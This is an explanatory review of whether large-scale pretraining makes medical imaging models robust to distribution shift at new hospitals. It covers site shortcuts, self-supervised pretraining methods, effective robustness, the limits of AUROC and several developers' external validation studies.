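# Does large-scale pretraining make medical imaging models robust at new hospitals?

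## Why an imaging model can fail at a new hospital, and why pretraining might help

Medical imaging models estimate something about a patient from an image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Most are neural networks, usually built by supervised training. Developers collect labeled images (pneumonia or no pneumonia), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The developers then test the network on images it has not trained on.

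An internal test evaluates a model on images from the same source as its training images. An external test uses images from another source, usually another hospital. Researchers often report the results of both as an AUROC (also written AUC), the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

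External scores are often lower than internal ones. The general term for the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

### What changes between one hospital and the next

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classified these differences by where they arise. One type, acquisition shift, is a change of scanner or imaging protocol. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, encountered this shift when they tested a classifier trained on Duke University mammograms at Emory University. GE machines made 63 of the 78 Duke test images, while Hologic machines made all 103 Emory images.

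Population shift is a change in the patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) found that patient ages differed widely between large public X-ray collections. Patients over 65 made up 62.6% of its cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection, but 11.9% of those from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

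Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is. In the breast study, 36 of the 78 Duke images showed a malignant lesion, against 27 of the 103 from Emory. Annotation shift is a change in the labelling rules. When a radiologist writes that pneumonia cannot be excluded, the CheXpert collection from Stanford keeps the finding as "uncertain", whereas ChestX-ray14 often forces such findings into yes or no. The same X-ray could therefore carry different labels in the two collections. (Castro and colleagues also list manifestation shift, where the disease itself looks different in the body.)

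Real hospitals rarely differ in only one of these ways. All three networks that Moffett and colleagues tested were worse at recognising malignancy at Emory, by 0.12 AUROC on average, although there were so few images that the confidence intervals overlapped. Scanners, patients, disease frequency and annotators all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop.

### Site shortcuts

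Shifts harm a model's performance more when they are correlated with the disease. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of younger men, then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. Because image quality and age are correlated in the training data, the model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Image quality would then be a site shortcut, which is a cue about where an image was made that a model uses in place of signs of disease.

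Two older chest X-ray studies show the mechanism. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of these images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

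The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the pooled score came from telling the two hospitals apart, which helps predict pneumonia because one had nearly thirty times as much of it as the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

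To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia prevalence of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but every unbalanced training set produced the same pattern. However, networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

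Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many were trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections could reveal the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half its performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When they swapped the small "left" and "right" markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the markers, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

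DeGrave and colleagues warn that any external test can fail to expose some shortcuts. If a model relies on the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and these also correlate with the disease at the second hospital, the external score will look fine.

The networks in these studies are old, but the signatures remain. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, even though they used only one view of the chest. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.993 out of 1.

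### What pretraining does

Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general collection, before developers adapt the network to a specific task. For years, that collection was mostly ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. With foundation models, developers extend the idea by training one model on broad data for use in many tasks. Few hospitals can label millions of scans, so developers usually train these models with self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the images themselves instead of human labels.

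Pretraining produces an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers are also called features. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the main methods for training encoders.

In **masked autoencoding**, the software cuts an image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and hides some of them. The encoder processes only the visible squares, and a second, smaller network, the decoder, uses its output to reconstruct the hidden ones. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error between the reconstruction and the original. Developers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

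**Contrastive learning** starts by making two altered copies of each image, say by cropping it differently and changing the contrast. The encoder must give the two copies similar embeddings and give other images different ones. In the common version the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, c)/τ) ]

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the two copies, *s* measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The sum runs over *b* and the embeddings *c* of the other images in the batch. The loss is small when *a* is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

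**Self-distillation**, the method behind DINO and DINOv2, doesn't require comparisons with other images. Two versions of the same network, a student and a teacher, receive different views of one image, and training adjusts the student's weights so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The outputs could also match if both networks gave the same output for every image, so the method includes safeguards against that.

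**Image-text matching** uses images paired with text. One encoder processes the image and another the text, and training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of other images' texts. OpenAI trained CLIP, a general model, this way on 400 million pairs. In medicine, the texts are typically radiology reports. The resulting models are called vision-language models, a term that also covers models that answer written questions about an image.

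A pretrained encoder needs a further step before it can diagnose anything. The simplest is a linear probe, which freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for some labelled local images, and fits a linear classifier to them. Fine-tuning continues training on the local labels and changes some or all of the encoder's weights. Zero-shot use needs no labelled examples for the task. With an image-text model, a user writes "chest X-ray with pneumonia" and "normal chest X-ray" and picks the description whose embedding is closer to the image's.

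### Why it should help, and why it may not

Pretraining might help by exposing a model to more varied data. A model trained at one hospital learns from one set of scanners and one kind of patient, and Castro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees good performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Foundation models typically learn from many medical centres, scanners and protocols. Zhang and Metaxas (2023) write in *On the Challenges and Perspectives of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that this gives the models' features "promising generalizability". They also expect such models to need fewer labelled images. Their article does not test either claim.

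Self-supervised pretraining might also help because it uses no labels. In the pneumonia study, recognising the hospital helped the model predict the labels because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Pretraining without labels gives a model no information about that difference, so the model cannot learn to associate a hospital with pneumonia at that stage.

But the encoder may still record the hospital, because self-supervised training favours any pattern that makes the task easier, including patterns specific to one hospital. An encoder trained to fill in a missing square of an image needs to capture the scanner's contrast and grain as well as the anatomy. One trained to tell an image from a batch of others can rule out most of them by recognising that they came from other hospitals. Hospitals also write reports in their own styles, so an image-text model can narrow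 down the right report by recognising the hospital. Variety in the pretraining data can therefore work against robustness, because telling hospitals apart becomes more useful as the collection includes more of them. Developers can reduce this effect by randomly altering colour and contrast during training, though hospital-specific differences in fine texture may remain.

A stored signature does no harm until a classifier uses it, and whether it does depends largely on the local labels. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, make this precise for a simple linear classifier. They suppose that the training images do not vary in every possible direction; perhaps all have the same brightness. They prove that training then ends at

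final weights = (a part fixed by the training data) + (the part of the starting weights that lies in directions where the training data never vary)

Pretraining affects the classifier only by setting its starting weights. It can therefore change how the classifier handles something absent from the local data, such as a new brightness, but not how it handles variation that the local data contain. If those data link a hospital's signature to pneumonia, the trained classifier will rely on the signature just as much whatever weights it started from.

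Deep networks are not linear classifiers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran experiments on everyday photographs. In one, the colour tint was correlated with the object in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. Fine-tuned pretrained networks had almost no advantage over networks trained from scratch in effective robustness, a measure that adjusts for the pretrained networks' higher overall accuracy. When the tint appeared only in the test photographs, the pretrained networks were clearly more robust. They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the training data.

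For hospitals, that would mean pretraining gives some protection against an unfamiliar scanner but little against a shortcut in the local labels. Most moves to a new hospital involve some of each, so the rule does not settle whether pretraining will help with medical images. It does support the hope that pretrained models will need fewer labels. In a hair-colour task, a pretrained model was more robust when fine-tuned on 64 examples chosen to remove the bias than when fine-tuned on the entire, biased dataset, and a hospital could plausibly check 64 images by hand.

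### Pretrained compared with what?

A claim that pretraining improves robustness always has a comparison behind it, and there are three that people often confuse.

One comparison, between a pretrained network and the same network trained from scratch, tests whether pretraining has any effect. The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies do not make this comparison, because their main networks had already trained on ImageNet. They do show that this modest form of pretraining does not eliminate shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an older, simpler network from random weights and a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features, and neither narrowed the gap between internal and external scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because the from-scratch network had a different design.

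Another comparison is between pretraining on medical images and pretraining on natural images. The argument for medical images is that photographs differ from scans in texture and structure, so ImageNet features often transfer poorly. Researchers make this comparison when they test RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, against a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both networks are pretrained, so a better result for RETFound doesn't show how a network trained from scratch would have done. If the two also differ in size or training recipe, the medical images may not be the reason RETFound did better.

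Testing claims about scale also requires comparing large and small pretraining. A clean test would keep the network and training procedure fixed and vary only the amount of data, but this is expensive. According to Zhang and Metaxas, academia and most companies cannot afford to train foundation models from scratch. Larger collections also tend to come from more hospitals, so size and variety increase together. They carry a greater risk of data overlap too, where images, patients or institutions from the pretraining data reappear in a test set that researchers call external. For example, an encoder pretrained on ChestX-ray14 has already processed X-rays from the NIH, with or without their labels, so its score on that collection is weak evidence of how well it would work at a new hospital.

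## How to separate robustness from higher accuracy overall

A pretrained model can beat an ordinary one at a new hospital without being any more robust, because it may be more accurate everywhere, including at the hospital where it was trained. Higher accuracy overall is useful, but a hospital could also get it from more local labels or a newer network design. To credit pretraining with robustness, researchers have to show that the model does better at the new hospital than they would expect from its accuracy at the training hospital.

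### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a test with distribution shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust, though it is less accurate on both tests, because its accuracy drops by 5 points and the second model's drops by 14.

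Their remedy is to work out how well a model with a given internal accuracy usually does on the shifted test. They take a set of comparison models trained without any special robustness technique, plot each model's external accuracy against its internal accuracy, and fit a line. Then

effective robustness = observed external accuracy − external accuracy predicted by the line

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it has a positive value.

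The points fall close to a straight line only after a change of scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%, so equal steps in accuracy are not equally hard. The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is accuracy, corrects for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same effect.

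Here is an invented example. Suppose many comparison models give the line

logit(external) = 0.9 × logit(internal) − 0.5

A supervised model with an internal accuracy of 0.88 has a logit of 1.99. The line maps this to 1.29, which converts back to a predicted external accuracy of 0.785. A pretrained model with an internal accuracy of 0.92 has a logit of 2.44, which the line maps to 1.70, for a predicted external accuracy of 0.845. The table shows two possible results for the pretrained model.

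| Invented case | Internal | Predicted external | Observed external | Points lost | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.88 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Pretrained model, result A | 0.92 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Pretrained model, result B | 0.92 | 0.845 | 0.870 | 5.0 | +0.025 |

In result A, the pretrained model is 6 points better than the supervised model at the new hospital, and its accuracy drops less from the internal test. Neither fact shows added robustness, because any model with an internal accuracy of 0.92 would be expected to do as well. On this line, the gap between internal and new-hospital accuracy narrows as models improve. The pretrained model exceeds this expectation only in result B, where the excess accounts for 2.5 points of its 8.5-point advantage over the supervised model.

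Effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls on both tests, so it is not enough for choosing a model. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in external accuracy that a technique produces. Some networks in their study had been trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet for ResNet-50, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. A hospital picking a model should look first at external accuracy, while effective robustness helps explain where that accuracy came from.

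### What happened with everyday photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted their line to the 78 standard ones. On ImageNetV2, a test set other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line accounted for nearly all the variation in external accuracy (an R² of 1.00 after rounding). Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, which were 1.1 to 2.1 points above it. More data alone did not guarantee this. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 below.

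Miller and colleagues extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including satellite images, where R² was 0.98. Changing the network's design, training time or number of training images moved models along the line. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both tests without adding effective robustness.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate than networks trained from scratch. On small photographs and satellite images, both kinds of network fell on the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on new data. On pictures from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles prepared the networks for cameras in new places, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

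They also give a mathematical model of why a line might appear. Two classes form two round clouds of points in a space of *d* dimensions. In the new setting, the original separation between the clouds is multiplied by α, their spread is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move some distance in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

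probit(external accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(internal accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so the random movement hardly matters. The other two changes affect every classifier alike. A pretrained model can rise above the line if its pretraining data contained information about the direction of the movement. For a hospital, that would mean a pretraining collection with images that differ from the local ones in the same way as the new hospital's images do. This fits the rule of thumb from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, that pretraining helps with variation missing from the local data.

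The image-text model CLIP departed much further from the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. But when the researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points while average accuracy under shift fell slightly, so most of the effective robustness disappeared. The paper also warns that a zero-shot model can still exploit a misleading cue that appears in both the pretraining and test data.

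CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests separately which of these differences could explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Training with captions did not make the network more robust. They also pretrained a network on images alone and fine-tuned it with class labels found by simple word matching in the captions. This network performed about as well as one trained CLIP-style on the same collection. They conclude that the more diverse training images explain nearly all of CLIP's robustness, with little or no contribution from language, the contrastive loss or the number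 of images.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) question how robust CLIP-style models are. Earlier comparisons used ImageNet as the internal test for every model, including those that had never trained on it. Those models scored lower on ImageNet, so the line relating internal to shifted accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy for them, and an ordinary result looked impressive. When Shi and colleagues instead used a test set drawn from the CLIP-style models' own training source, the ImageNet-trained models looked more robust.

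When external accuracy was predicted from both internal tests together, by fitting a plane instead of a line, the average effective robustness of CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a collection of web images with text, fell from 5.96 points to zero. For models trained on YFCC, a Flickr collection, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from the choice of internal test, though varied data can still be a good way to get high accuracy under shift.

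The same bias could easily arise in medicine. Suppose researchers compare a network trained only at hospital A with a zero-shot model pretrained at twenty other hospitals, and use hospital A for the internal test. Neither the internal nor the external test uses a hospital where the zero-shot model was trained, so its accuracy may drop little between them, however good or bad the model is. Correcting for this requires an internal test for each training source, which is impossible when developers keep their pretraining data private. Mixing different types of model also causes problems. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 36 vision-only and 39 vision-language models and found that the two groups followed separate lines, so a single line would misjudge at least one group.

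### The line may not hold in medicine

Camelyon17, the one multi-hospital medical dataset that Miller and colleagues included, was among their exceptions. Models decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. The external patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Models with about 95% internal accuracy had external accuracies ranging from roughly 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

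For networks trained from scratch, R² was only 0.40. Averaging each design over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation between runs was not the main cause of the low value. With ImageNet pretraining, R² was 0.05. Randomly altering colours during training, to imitate differences between hospitals, raised R² to 0.77 and considerably improved average external accuracy.

The test set may be partly responsible, because all the external patches came from ten slides at one hospital. Patches from the same slide resemble one another, so thousands of them provide much less information than patches from thousands of separate patients would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with photographs by building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a smaller number of originals. As the number of originals grew, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94.

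*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make internal and external accuracy negatively correlated. Both conditions are plausible in medical imaging, because many X-ray collections have labels that software extracted from reports, and site shortcuts are common.

Miller and colleagues cite other researchers who did find linear trends in one area of medicine, magnetic resonance imaging. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found that models trained on several scanners and body parts were at least as robust as models trained on the best single source, with no loss of internal performance. This supports training on varied data, although these models reconstruct images from scanner measurements rather than diagnose disease.

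Researchers have to check that internal and external accuracy follow a line at each new set of hospitals before using that line to measure effective robustness. Where internal accuracy barely predicts external accuracy, as in Camelyon17, effective robustness has no reliable baseline, and it is better to report the spread of external results over several training runs and hospitals.

### What else moves an external score

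Taori and colleagues chose photographs whose labels people had carefully reviewed, so a perfect classifier would score about the same on both tests. Hospital datasets rarely meet that condition, so a model's external score can change because the patients or labels make the test easier or harder, even if the model recognises disease equally well.

Fitting a line to raw accuracies from two hospitals mixes disease frequency with robustness when a disease is much more common at one of them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 and tested them on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert and from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, was present in 2.5% of the NIH test images and 31% of the Stanford ones. A program that always answered "no" would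 therefore be 97.5% accurate at the NIH and 69% accurate at Stanford.

How common a disease is also affects precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. If a classifier caught 80% of enlarged hearts and wrongly flagged 10% of the other patients at both hospitals, its precision would be 17% at the NIH and 78% at Stanford. In the study, one network, a DenseNet, had a precision of 0.358 over twelve findings at the NIH and 0.529 over eight at Stanford, although its average AUROC on the eight shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on how common the disease is. Rafferty and Rajan found that this area fell by up to 0.411 when they moved CheXpert-trained models to other collections, and that it generally dropped more than AUROC did. Some of that difference may come from how common each disease was.

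Accuracy also depends on how difficult the cases are. Large, obvious tumours are easier to find than early ones, and healthy volunteers are easier to rule out than patients with another lung disease. The external task can also be easier. *TAP-Path* (2026), a study of compressed pathology models, used 32 classes in its internal test but only two cancer types in its external test. *TAP-Path* warns against reading its higher external accuracy, about 91%, as a sign that generalisation improves under shift.

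Label quality can raise or lower a model's score, because a wrong label counts against the model even when the model is right. The DenseNet's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi over the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare. They link the rise to cleaner labels, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

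External labels that are less accurate than the internal ones can exaggerate a drop in performance. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert and reported that AUROC was 7 to 13 points lower on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. Three radiologists labelled the internal test set, which was CheXpert's validation set, but software labelled the external one, so some of the drop may reflect worse labels.

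### What AUROC hides

AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If every score at the new hospital were halved, AUROC would not change. It also does not change when a disease becomes more common, provided the mix of patients within the diseased and healthy groups stays the same. These properties make AUROC useful for comparing hospitals, but a clinic has to act on a threshold, a score above which it treats the result as positive.

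Chapagai and colleagues set their thresholds on NIH data and did not change them for other hospitals. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it detected about one of the 121 cases. Its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients fairly well, but almost none of the patients with edema scored above the threshold.

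*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) provides a larger and milder example, with 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals. Mean AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 at the development hospital. For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, AUROC was 0.983 but sensitivity was only 67%. Choosing a new threshold on local patients could recover much of the lost sensitivity, but this would require collecting local labels.

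Calibration can also fail without affecting AUROC. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of disease have the disease. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their networks' probabilities on CheXpert by temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant. On MIMIC-CXR, the adjustment made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions for both diseases tested. For one network's errors on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), average confidence rose from 0.721 to 0.764. The adjustment could not change AUROC, because dividing by a positive constant preserves the ranking of patients.

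Measuring only AUROC may hide a benefit of pretraining. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the brightness, contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays. AUROC mostly stayed stable, but sensitivity and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold changed. For a vision transformer, those rates changed much more without ImageNet pretraining, even though pretraining changed its AUROC on unaltered MIMIC-CXR images by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

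### Why two models and one hospital are not enough

A line fitted to two models' accuracy at the original and new hospitals passes through both points, so neither model can lie above it. If the pretrained model under test is left out of the fit, the one remaining point doesn't determine a line. This limits every head-to-head comparison at one outside hospital, such as RETFound against the general-purpose encoder DINOv2.

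Zhang and colleagues compared two networks whose ranking on pneumothorax (air around a lung) reversed between the internal and external tests, but the reversal could be due to chance. The DenseNet had the higher internal AUROC, 0.935 to 0.914, and the lower external AUROC, 0.810 to 0.836. A line through these two points would slope downwards, as if models with higher internal accuracy did worse at new hospitals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that internal AUROC does not predict robustness. However, the internal test had only 202 images, the confidence intervals overlap on both tests, and the two networks were practically tied on pleural effusion in Boston.

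A second external hospital also matters because a model may happen to suit the first one's combination of scanner, patients and labels. Extra comparison models are easier to get than a second hospital. Training on random subsets of the data moves ordinary models along the line, so researchers can train one design on, say, 5%, 20% and 50% of the local images and use the results to help draw the line.

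Few if any of the 2025 and 2026 studies of medical foundation models compute effective robustness, and many lack the external test score needed to do so. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of 705 studies, could confirm an independent external test in only 173 of them (24.5%). Studies that do test externally tend to report the drop from internal to external performance. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports AUROC drops of 0.9 to 2.7 points on external data. These small drops are encouraging, but the drop alone cannot show whether a model is more robust than others with the same internal accuracy.

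*nnFoundation* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in 3D scans, goes further by reporting the share of its internal score that each model retains externally. It uses Dice scores, which measure how well an outline overlaps the reference, and averages them over seven pairs of internal and external tests. A pretrained convolutional network scored 0.849 internally and 0.749 externally, retaining 88%. The same design trained from scratch scored 0.824 and 0.704, retaining 85%. This resembles result A in the invented example because the pretrained network did better on every measure.

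As a rough check, a line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, drawn through the from-scratch network, would predict an external score of 0.741 for the pretrained one. That would account for 3.7 of the 4.5 points by which it beat the from-scratch network externally, and a somewhat steeper line would account for all of them. The study's pretrained transformer is more suggestive of a separate gain in robustness. It scored 0.822 internally, almost the same as the from-scratch convolutional network, but 0.727 externally against that network's 0.704. However, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the two networks differ in design as well as pretraining.

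### Checks for an external validation table

- Find the internal and external scores of every model. Without both, nobody can separate robustness from higher accuracy overall.
- Look for two models with nearly equal internal scores, and compare their external scores. If no such pair exists, convert the scores to logits and see whether the pretrained model's lead is larger externally than internally. This is a rough guide, because the true slope is unknown.
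- Count the comparison models and the external hospitals. A fitted line needs many models with a wide range of internal scores, and a claim about new hospitals in general needs several of them.
- Count patients with the disease, or slides in pathology, instead of images or patches. Twenty positive cases cannot settle a difference of 0.02 in AUROC.
- Compare disease frequency, patient age, the type of image and the number of classes on the two sides.
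- Check who or what produced the labels at each hospital, and whether "positive" means the same thing.
- Look for sensitivity and specificity at a threshold that the researchers fixed before the external test, along with a measure of calibration. A high AUROC does not guarantee either.
- Find out which hospitals supplied the pretraining images. They determine which test is really internal for each model.

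## External tests by the developers of pretrained models

The claim that pretraining helps medical imaging models generalise to new hospitals was first based on three studies published between 2021 and 2023. Two came from Google, and the third, from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, introduced the retinal model RETFound. Newer encoders have since replaced the networks in all three.

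All three studies compared one way of pretraining with another. None included a network without pretraining, so they cannot show how much pretraining adds.

### Pretraining on more photographs

*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pretraining on a larger collection of everyday photographs improves medical imaging networks. It used Big Transfer, a family of networks that Google had trained to label photographs from one of three collections: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) or JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images with noisy labels. The networks had between 24 million and 380 million weights. The baseline was an ordinary ResNet-50, also pretrained on ImageNet.

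The researchers fine-tuned the networks on three tasks and then tested them on images from a second source without further training. They fine-tuned the chest X-ray networks on CheXpert and tested them on NIH images. For mammography, they fine-tuned on UK images and tested on images from a Chicago hospital. For skin images, they fine-tuned on data from a US teledermatology service and tested on data from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

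The key result was on chest X-rays, where the best and worst networks differed by about 1 point of AUROC on CheXpert but by more than 4 points on the NIH images. Mustafa and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining protects against distribution shift.

Nearly half of that 4-point spread comes from a single network. The worst performer on the NIH images, at 0.728, was a Big Transfer network pretrained on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50, which had the same size and the same pretraining images, scored 0.750, and the best network scored 0.769. The best network led the ordinary one by 1.2 points on CheXpert and 1.9 points on the NIH images, so the two datasets differ much less on this comparison than 1 point against 4 suggests.

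The study includes a rare comparison of pretraining on small and large collections with the network held fixed, although the collections also differ in content and labels. The table shows AUROC for the four chest X-ray networks.

| Network | CheXpert, ImageNet start | CheXpert, JFT start | NIH, ImageNet start | NIH, JFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| 101 layers | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
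| 50 layers, triple width | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| 101 layers, triple width | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.769 |

For the smallest network, the larger collection added almost nothing on CheXpert and 2.7 points on the NIH images. That looks like a real gain in robustness, although the 2.7 points are measured from the one anomalous score. The other three networks gained an average of 0.4 points on CheXpert and 0.6 on the NIH images.

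There are enough networks for a rough estimate of effective robustness. A line through the ImageNet-pretrained networks, excluding the anomalous one, has a slope of about 1. The eight networks pretrained on the two larger collections range from 0.8 points below this line to 0.8 points above it (the largest JFT network), and their average is almost exactly on it. Including the anomalous network makes the line fit badly and puts the average 0.2 points above it. Neither line is precise, because all the CheXpert scores fall within about 1 point of each other, but both give little sign that more photographs made chest X-ray networks more robust in general.

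In addition, the paper's list of NIH labels contains only three of the five findings that the networks learned to predict on CheXpert, so the two averages may cover different diseases.

On the other two tasks, most of the improvement came from changing the network. The largest network pretrained on JFT beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 1.5 points on the US mammograms and 6.3 points of accuracy on the Australian and New Zealand skin photographs. The same large network pretrained only on ImageNet scored 0.6 and 0.9 points lower than the JFT version, so the bigger collection contributed only those amounts. For chest X-rays, it contributed 1.3 of the 1.9 points.

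The drops were about the same size for the ordinary network and the largest JFT network. On mammograms, AUROC fell by 12.9 points between the UK and the US for the ordinary network and by 12.6 for the largest JFT network. On skin photographs, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 22.3% for the ordinary network and from 64.0% to 28.6% for the largest. The skin test was particularly severe because the clinics mostly saw cancers, while the training cases were mostly conditions such as eczema and psoriasis. The mammography drops are approximate because the UK and US scores come from different networks. The networks behind the UK scores had trained on some US mammograms, so the researchers retrained networks on UK images alone for the US test.

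### Adding unlabelled medical images

Google's next study, *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022), added a second round of pretraining in a method called REMEDIS. The researchers started with a Big Transfer network trained on JFT-300M, continued training it on unlabelled medical images with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and then fine-tuned it on labelled images for a specific task. The journal version appeared in 2023 as *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging*.

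The team ran a separate second round of training for each type of image. For the retina, they used 2.3 million fundus photographs (colour pictures of the back of the eye). For pathology, they used 50 million small patches from slides of 32 cancer types. For chest X-rays, they combined the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR training images.

The developers compared REMEDIS on six tasks with two networks that had no pretraining on medical images, one pretrained on JFT-300M and the other on ImageNet. They did not include a network trained from scratch because earlier work had found that such networks did worse. REMEDIS had the highest score on external data in every task before any retraining at the new site.

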